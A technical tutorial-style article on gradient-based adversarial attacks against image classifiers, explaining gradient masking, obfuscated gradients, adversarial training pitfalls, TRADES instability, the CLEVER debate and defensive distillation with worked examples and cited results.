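# Circumventing gradient masking in adversarial attacks on neural networks

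## How gradient-based attacks work

A neural network can classify ordinary photographs very accurately and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies them. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a change. Most attacks compute the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel, and then move every pixel in the direction that increases the error. This works only if the gradient is informative. In some networks it is zero, undefined, noisy or misleading even though adversarial examples exist, which researchers call gradient masking. Circumventing it means finding a usable direction another way, often by repairing a single step of the ordinary attack.

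The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made hardly perceptible changes to pictures that AlexNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". They also compared these changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

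### The classifier, its loss and the attacker's limit

A classifier with K classes takes an input x (for an image, a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1) and computes one score per class. These scores, z₁ to z_K, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit. If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

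L(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability p_y near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise it.

The threat model, the set of assumptions under which someone claims that a network is secure, determines what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes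 the usual norms for images. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. A common L∞ budget is 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to that amount.

Real attackers do not confine themselves to norm-bounded changes, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited". They argue that it is still useful because a network that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

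Writing δ for the perturbation, the attack becomes a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest δ that produces a chosen wrong label. The budget version uses the loss L as a proxy for the attacker's goal, a wrong label. With two classes the proxy is perfect, because the label is wrong exactly when L exceeds log 2, about 0.693. With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees an error and a loss below log 2 rules one out, but in between either can happen. Some attacks therefore maximise the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, which is positive exactly when the network makes an error.

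### From the loss back to the pixels

To raise the loss L, the attacker needs the input gradient, which is the derivative of L with respect to each pixel with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation computes it as in training, but continues past the first layer of weights to the pixels.

A network is a chain of simple operations, each with a local derivative. The derivative of multiplying by a weight is that weight, and the derivative of an activation function is its slope at the current input. A pixel influences the loss along many paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its local derivatives, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel is the sum over all paths. For example, a path through a weight of 0.8, an activation function with slope 0.25, a weight of −1.5 and a last factor of −0.4 from the softmax and loss contributes 0.8 × 0.25 × (−1.5) × (−0.4)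 = 0.12. Backpropagation computes the sum without listing the paths, by working backwards from the loss one layer at a time and reusing the derivatives it has already computed.

The last factor has a simple form. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit zᵢ is pᵢ for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct class, so the input gradient is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes

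Each path's contribution to the gradient is a product, so a single zero factor removes it. If every path contains a zero, the input gradient is exactly zero and gives the attacker no information. The zeros can be in different layers, but one layer with zero slope that every path must cross is enough, such as a rounding step in front of the classifier. If this step rounds each pixel to the nearest of 16 levels, its slope is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of the whole system. An attack can still succeed, because pushing a pixel across a rounding boundary changes the classifier's input. The gradient misses these changes because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, while the attacker's budget allows a move of finite size.

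### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Even with a good gradient, maximising the loss of a deep network exactly is usually out of reach. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation around x:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where g = ∇L(x)

Under a maximum-norm limit each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when each term is largest, which happens at δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

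x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

This step is the exact optimum for the linearised loss, apart from any clipping needed to keep pixels between 0 and 1, and it raises that loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. A targeted version subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the attacker's target class. The formula uses only the signs of g, so a gradient a million times smaller gives the same x' unless the computer rounds it to zero.

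A classifier with four pixels and two classes shows the arithmetic. Let the correct logit exceed the wrong one by a margin

m = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.8

At x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.5, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.62) times the weights, or about (−0.76, 0.38, −1.13, 0.76). With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raises the other two, which gives x' = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). The margin falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.3. The probability of the correct class is now 0.43, the loss is 0.85, and the predicted label is wrong. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels by exactly 0.1 up or down, only two change the label.

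Random changes become much less effective than FGSM as the number of pixels grows. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that for n inputs with an average weight size of w, the FGSM change shifts a linear score by εwn, which grows in proportion to n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Changes with random signs mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.1, FGSM shifts the score by 3.92, while a random pattern typically shifts it by 0.14.

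FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a nonlinear maxout network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The researchers took this as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

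Later work has cast doubt on that explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, with a different linear function in each of many regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path between them is much less linear than a path in a random direction. This weakens the theory more than it does the attack, because FGSM can succeed across several linear regions as long as most of the gradient's signs at x still give the direction that increases the loss farther from x. Otherwise, one large step can miss adversarial examples that a more careful search would find.

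### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) Each iteration computes

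xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For the maximum norm that only means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value, and to between 0 and 1. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the best result.

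PGD does no better than FGSM on the four-pixel classifier. The signs of the gradient never change, so steps of 0.04 from x reach the FGSM answer on the third iteration and stay there. The extra computation helps when the signs change between steps.

The loss of a deep network has many separate local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor ones. They ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD does.

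Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a perturbation that raises a loss, but the attacker's aim is to change the predicted label, so the choice of loss affects how often the attack succeeds. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared attacks on 43 networks trained to resist maximum-norm perturbations. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced the networks' average test accuracy to 54.84%, and a version that adjusts its own step size reduced it to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed step but maximising the difference between logits had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy to 50.42%. PGD is thus better thought of as a family of attacks whose strength depends on choices such as the loss and the step size.

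### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD both run backpropagation through the network under attack, so they need white-box access, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defence around them. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the predicted label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places gray-box cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

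Black-box attacks are the more practical threat, but researchers mostly test defences under white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The principle still allows a defence to keep a small, replaceable secret, comparable to an encryption key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), for instance, gives the attacker everything except the random numbers that a defence draws at test time, and the attacker still knows their distribution.

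An attacker without access to the target network's gradients can use a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation using the gradients of a surrogate network and applies it to the target. The surrogate is a different or modified network that the attacker can inspect. Transfer attacks work because separately trained networks often misclassify the same perturbed inputs.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

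Evaluators summarise an attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack with a given budget. Defenders want to know the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also miss one because it tries only some of the permitted perturbations. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore at least as high as true robust accuracy, and may be much higher.

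The bound changed in Mądry and colleagues' own experiments. They trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using adversarial examples from PGD as training data. They then attacked each trained network in several ways.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Transfer: PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
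| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run (40 steps; 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, longer run (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Within each column, the network and the budget stay the same and only the search changes. Using FGSM alone would overestimate the CIFAR-10 network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. The last row is also an upper bound on robustness.

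An evaluator can tighten the upper bound by running several different attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly ones designed to allow them, but Carlini and colleagues note that the computation is often intractable for arbitrary networks of even modest size. Most published claims of robustness therefore rest on failed attacks rather than proofs.

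Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that does not, on more than 50 published models. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They attributed the overestimates to badly tuned attacks in some evaluations and to masked gradients in others.

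## What gradient masking is and what it is not

Gradient masking is easy to mistake for robustness, because both make a gradient-based attack fail.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They attacked classifiers that they could only query for labels. They trained a substitute network on those labels, then used perturbations crafted on the substitute to attack the original classifier. They noticed that many defences merely produce a model that "does not have useful gradients". Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which example is most similar, so the output has no useful gradient. The classifier still makes mistakes, and an attacker can find them using a smooth imitation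 of it.

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) makes the same point with a thought experiment. An image classifier outputs 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. Its owner then switches it to a mode that outputs only the most likely class, here "airplane". A tiny change to the image now doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. This makes adversarial examples harder to find, but the classifier still mistakes all the same altered airplane images for cats.

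Early descriptions associated gradient masking with flat model outputs. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), for example, describes defences that smooth a model's output until its gradients are close to zero. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses the term more broadly, to include gradients that are too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction, and losses that curve far more sharply in some directions than in others.

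A definition that covers all these cases is that a network masks its gradients at an input x, for a budget ε, if some perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε changes the label but following the input gradient does not lead to such a perturbation. A network is truly robust at x if no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

### Flat functions, cliffs and tiny gradients

Suppose a network's input is a single pixel. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 when the pixel is below some threshold and 0.01 when it is above. The pixel starts at 0.5, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. If the threshold is 0.7, the gradient is zero and the attack fails, but this is not masking, because there are no adversarial examples within the attacker's range. If the threshold is 0.58, the gradient is masked, because it is still zero at 0.5 even though every value between 0.58 and 0.6 is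 an adversarial example.

Measuring the gradient at 0.5 cannot distinguish these two networks, because they are identical for every pixel value below 0.58. Whether a gradient is masked depends on the whole permitted region, and therefore on the budget. If ε grows to 0.25, the network with its threshold at 0.7 also has adversarial examples, and the same zero gradient now counts as masked. PGD with random starts would sometimes succeed against the network with its threshold at 0.58, since one start in ten lands beyond the threshold, but the gradient contributes nothing to that success. With thousands of pixels, an attacker can seldom rely on random starts alone.

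A tiny gradient, unlike a zero one, still has signs that FGSM can use. Multiplying both logits of the four-pixel classifier from the FGSM example by 20 leaves every input's label unchanged, so the adversarial examples are the same as before. But the margin at x rises from 0.5 to 10, and the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995. The gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of about 400, from about (−0.76, 0.38, −1.13, 0.76) to about (−0.0018, 0.0009, −0.0027, 0.0018). Its signs are unchanged, so FGSM still returns x' = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6), which the classifier mislabels.

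The scale of the gradient also makes no difference to PGD with sign steps, or to an L2 attack that divides the gradient by its length. But a small gradient can make an attack fail if the attack adds the raw gradient times a fixed step size. With a step size of 0.1, the largest change to a pixel drops from 0.11 to 0.0003.

The second condition in the definition leaves some room for judgement, because attackers can follow a gradient in more than one way. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. The network's accuracy was 71% on unaltered images, 77% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and 0% under PGD with the same budget. The gradient at the original image is useless, but the gradients along PGD's path are good enough to break the network every time. Gomes therefore treats masking as a matter of degree,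 which seems sensible.

### Causes, and the narrower term "obfuscated gradients"

The simplest cause is saturation, where a unit's output barely changes when its input changes. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, has a slope of about 0.00005 at an input of 10. Multiplying eleven such slopes along one path gives about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format, so the computer stores zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, causes a similar problem in the softmax.

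Non-differentiable steps, such as JPEG compression or rounding pixel values, have no useful gradient even in exact arithmetic. Randomness makes the gradient unreliable. If a defence resizes each image at random before classifying it, the attacker computes a gradient for one size and the network then classifies the image at another.

Very long computations can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large, because they multiply it repeatedly. Suppose a defence feeds its output back in as input a hundred times. If each pass multiplies the gradient by 0.5, it shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, and with a factor of 1.5 it grows about 4 × 10¹⁷ times.

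A gradient can also have an ordinary size but point the wrong way. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes one version of this, imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and sends the attack in a poor direction.

Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, usually because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients depend on randomness at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

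A defence can obfuscate gradients without its designer intending it, as when someone adds JPEG compression to clean up adversarial noise. The term "obfuscated" excludes masking that a network with an ordinary architecture acquires in training. The border is not sharp, since Athalye and colleagues also classify some fully differentiable defences as having shattered gradients if following the gradient does not lead to a high loss. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) complicates the classification further. It attributes masking to label smoothing, which trains a network towards softened targets such as 90% instead of 100%, and argues that this need not involve shattered, random or vanishing gradients.

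### Learned masking in single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training adds perturbed images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Ideally it finds the weights that

minimise the average over the data of max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Finding the worst δ for every image is expensive, so some researchers substitute the result of a single gradient step:

minimise the average over the data of L(x_FGSM, y)

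In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that training a network to minimize its loss at the FGSM example, x_FGSM, has two very different kinds of solution. The network may become robust, with low loss for every permitted perturbation δ. Or the loss may be low at x_FGSM but high elsewhere in the perturbation budget, because FGSM's linear approximation no longer fits the loss. Training can reach this second, degenerate solution because the weights determine both where x_FGSM lies and how the network classifies it. The researchers compared this to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

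They looked for the effect in an existing Inception v3 network, which classifies images from the large photograph collection ImageNet. It had been trained against Step-LL, a one-step targeted FGSM attack that aims for the class with the lowest probability. On 1,000 test images, Step-LL achieved on average 19% of the loss of a strong iterative attack against an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% against the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

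Flatness cannot explain this, because the average length of the gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10). Tramèr and colleagues found sharp curvature close to the images, so the gradient there poorly predicts the loss farther away. Gomes later plotted the same pattern in CIFAR-10 networks. Along the gradient direction, the loss of an undefended network rises quickly and stays high, while the loss of a robust network rises slowly. The loss of a masked network rises sharply close to the image and then drops.

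If the misleading curvature is confined to the neighbourhood of the image, an attacker can leave that neighbourhood before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did so with a random first step:

x' = x + α·sign(r), where r is Gaussian noise

x_adv = x' + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x'))

The Step-LL version replaces the last term with a step towards the least likely class. No pixel moves by more than α + (ε − α) = ε, so the attack stays within the budget, and it still needs only one gradient. With α = ε/2, it uses half of the budget for noise. The table gives the resulting error rates on ImageNet, with a budget of 16 of the 256 brightness levels.

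| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL, transferred from an undefended Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps of iterative Step-LL | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Step-LL raises the error by less than five percentage points, so judged by that attack alone, adversarial training appears to have nearly solved the problem. Perturbations computed on a different network raise the error more than the network's own, although an attacker with full access should do better than one without. Taking a random step before the gradient step raises the error to 64.8%, more than two gradient steps do. In this network, a random direction was therefore a better first step than the gradient at the original image. In the ordinary network, the two-step attack is stronger,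 as expected.

The perturbations from the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 had an error rate of 31.1% on them, compared with 39.2% on perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. This supports the view that adversarial training made the attack produce weaker perturbations, in addition to making the trained network resistant to them.

Training on larger perturbations does not always prevent gradient masking, although Papernot and colleagues had concluded that it does. They trained MNIST networks on FGSM examples and attacked them with perturbations of size 0.3. When the training perturbations were of size 0.15, the direct attack succeeded on 10% of images and the attack through a substitute on 39%, a clear sign of masking. When they were of size 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. Tramèr and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with FGSM at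 0.3, but one of these networks misclassified 3.7% of direct FGSM examples and 29.3% of those transferred from another architecture.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not help much either. An MNIST network trained that way classified over 90% of the random-step examples correctly, but only 18% of those from a 20-step PGD attack. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot change. In two Inception v3 networks trained this way, Step-LL rose to 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss. The highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0% and 33.4%. Direct attacks with several steps or a random start remained about as effective as before, so a network can have more informative gradients and still be easy to break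 for an attacker who can compute them.

### Masking in TRADES

Training on a multi-step attack makes the degenerate solution harder to reach. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, for example. But several steps do not rule masking out, as experiments with TRADES show. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019, which minimises

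L(x, y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)), where the maximum is over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The second term, weighted by β, penalises any change in the output under attack, regardless of the correct label.

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network several times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used a ten-step attack in training and changed only the random seed between runs. One typical run had an accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. Another run had 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. A developer who chose between the two by PGD accuracy would pick the second network, which has about half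 the AutoAttack accuracy of the first.

Most of the difference came from Square Attack, the only attack in AutoAttack that uses no gradients. On its own it reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, while each of the three gradient-based attacks left it at about 19%.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight percentage points above its accuracy under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, all 30 runs with β = 1 were unstable, but only one of 30 was with β = 6. With β = 3, instability depended on the batch size, which is the number of images used for each weight update. All ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven of ten at 256 and none at 512. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, occurring in one of 18 runs.

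Li and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for single-step training. The network can keep its output steady under the training attack either by becoming robust or by making that attack ineffective. In the unstable run they examined closely, accuracy on perturbed training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, as it did in Gomes's FGSM-trained network.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update. The researchers imitated this by adding noise to ten batches of images whenever a warning measure passed a threshold. On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, matching the ordinary runs. TRADES can evidently move into and out of masking, so a claim about its robustness has to be checked for each trained network.

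The warning measure, the first-order stationary condition, is the amount by which the linearised loss could still rise from the point where PGD stopped. It suits gradients that point the wrong way, but it would miss a saturated network because it is zero whenever the gradient is zero. Talluri, whose preprint lists the supposed safety of TRADES among five contradictions in the literature, has built the measure into an automated testing toolkit as an early check for masking.

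### The dispute over CLEVER

Failed attacks cannot by themselves distinguish masking from robustness, so one might instead use a score that involves no attack, such as CLEVER. It estimates how far an input can move before its label could change. Let g(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of some other class, so that the network cannot predict the other class while g is positive. If the gradient of g has length at most M everywhere in the region around x, then a perturbation of L2 length ‖δ‖ lowers g by at most M·‖δ‖, so no perturbation shorter than g(x)/M can make the network predict the other class. With g(x) = 2 and M = 10, that distance is 0.2.

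Computing M exactly is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER measures the gradient at many random points near x and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. The result is capped at the radius of the sampled region.

Goodfellow objected that masking corrupts the estimate of M. His counterexample puts a staircase function, h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, in front of an ordinary network. With c = 255, the staircase does little more than round the pixels to the brightness levels of a standard image file, so the network works as usual and is still vulnerable. But the staircase's slope is zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets the highest possible score.

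CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz continuous functions, whose steepness has a finite limit, so it excludes a staircase, which jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The resulting function satisfies the theory's condition, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost certainly miss them. He added that finite precision turns every non-constant function on a digital computer into a staircase, and that saturated sigmoid units can have gradients that round to zero. In such cases, CLEVER gives a high score without warning the user.

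*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied in the same year that the score is a white-box tool, so the evaluator knows about the staircase. The evaluator can apply the staircase as usual on the forward pass and treat it as the identity function during backpropagation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had developed for attacks. CLEVER also works with logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and its random sampling should escape masking confined to the immediate area around an image.

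Weng and colleagues tested the backpropagation fix on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two masking steps, reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and applying JPEG compression. For randomly chosen target classes, the average robustness score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with the bit reduction and 0.278 with JPEG. Neither step made the network look more robust, and the researchers concluded that they had resolved the concerns about gradient masking.

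Weng and colleagues had fixed the part of the problem that involves known, replaceable steps. Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows the cause of the masking might get a reasonable estimate by removing it, but he worried about users who do not know the cause. Working with logits avoids saturation in the softmax but not in the hidden layers, and Weng and colleagues promise a reasonable score only if backpropagation does not fail. The kind of learned masking found in Inception v3 should be less of a problem for CLEVER, because the gradients near the images there are unusually large, and large gradients lower the score.

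## Saturated output layers and the rescaling of logits

The easiest form of gradient masking to repair occurs in the softmax, the last step of a classifier. When a network is extremely confident, its softmax is nearly flat, so a small change to the input barely changes the loss. Dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient by lowering the confidence without changing the predicted label.

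### How confidence removes the gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The first term of the loss contributes the −1 for the correct class. The second contributes the probabilities, because its derivative with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = pᵢ.

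Let Δ be the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one. Since pᵢ = p_y·exp(zᵢ − z_y), no wrong class can have a probability above exp(−Δ), and no entry of the gradient can exceed (K − 1)·exp(−Δ) in absolute value. With ten classes, this bound is 0.06 at a gap of 5, 0.0004 at a gap of 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at a gap of 20. The input gradient shrinks at the same exponential rate.

The loss saturates in this way only while the network is confident and correct. When the prediction is wrong and p_y is close to zero, the loss gradient with respect to the logits has an entry close to −1 for the correct class. A targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen class t, also has a large gradient in exact arithmetic while p_t is small, because the entry for t is p_t − 1. But some attacks use the derivatives of the probabilities instead of the loss. The derivative of p_t with respect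 to its own logit is p_t(1 − p_t), which is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain for or against class t.

### Rounding and underflow

The components of a tiny gradient keep their signs until they become too small for the computer's number format to represent. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the logit gap Δ at which exp(−Δ) reaches the smallest value that each common format can represent.

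| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap Δ at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6355 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 103.2789 |
| 64-bit | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 744.4401 |

Rounding can distort the gradient well before that. With two classes, p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(−Δ) rounds to exactly 1 once Δ exceeds about 16.6, so p_y − 1 becomes zero. The wrong class's entry, exp(−Δ), stays nonzero until Δ passes 103. Between these two limits, the computed gradient includes only the wrong class's contribution, which can point in a different direction from the full gradient.

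The four-pixel classifier from the FGSM example shows both failures. Let its logits be z_y = 3x₁ + 3x₃ − x₄ for the correct class and z_w = x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + 0.8 for the wrong one, which gives the same margin as before. At x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) the logits are 2.8 and 2.3, a margin of 0.5. FGSM with ε = 0.1 still succeeds when both logits are multiplied by 20, but larger multipliers stop it in 32-bit arithmetic.

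| Multiplier | Gap at x | Signs of the computed gradient | Original margin after FGSM | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | −, +, −, + | −0.3 | wrong |
| 100 | 50 | +, +, 0, + | 0.4 | correct |
| 250 | 125 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | correct |

With a multiplier of 100, only the wrong class's part of the gradient remains nonzero. FGSM then raises the first pixel when it should lower it, and leaves the third pixel unchanged. With a multiplier of 250, FGSM returns the original image. Using 64-bit numbers would not fix the attack in either case, because the sum rounds to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic at a gap of about 37. Dividing the logits by the multiplier before the softmax fixes both failures.

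### Defensive distillation

A well-known defence produced this kind of saturation by accident. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a larger one. Distillation uses a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

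1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities, which serve as "soft" labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The soft labels contain information about how similar the classes are. For a badly written 7, the first network might assign a probability of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", whereas an ordinary label would assign 1 to "7". Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother classifier. They also showed that for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They argued that training stores this low sensitivity in the weights, so that it remains when the temperature returns to 1, but said this needed further formal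 analysis.

They tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. For each of 100 test images, they tried to produce all nine wrong labels by changing at most 112 input values. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

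The gradients fell even more. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 8 had a mean gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ without distillation, compared with 7,908 at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues summarised this as a reduction by a factor of up to 10³⁰ and took it as a sign of smoothness. But they ran their computations in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the attack was working with gradients close to the limit of what the format can represent.

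Their own data contain another hint of saturation. For the CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 20, they report an average confidence of 81.06%, counting each misclassified image as zero. The network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence on the images it classified correctly must have averaged about 99.6%.

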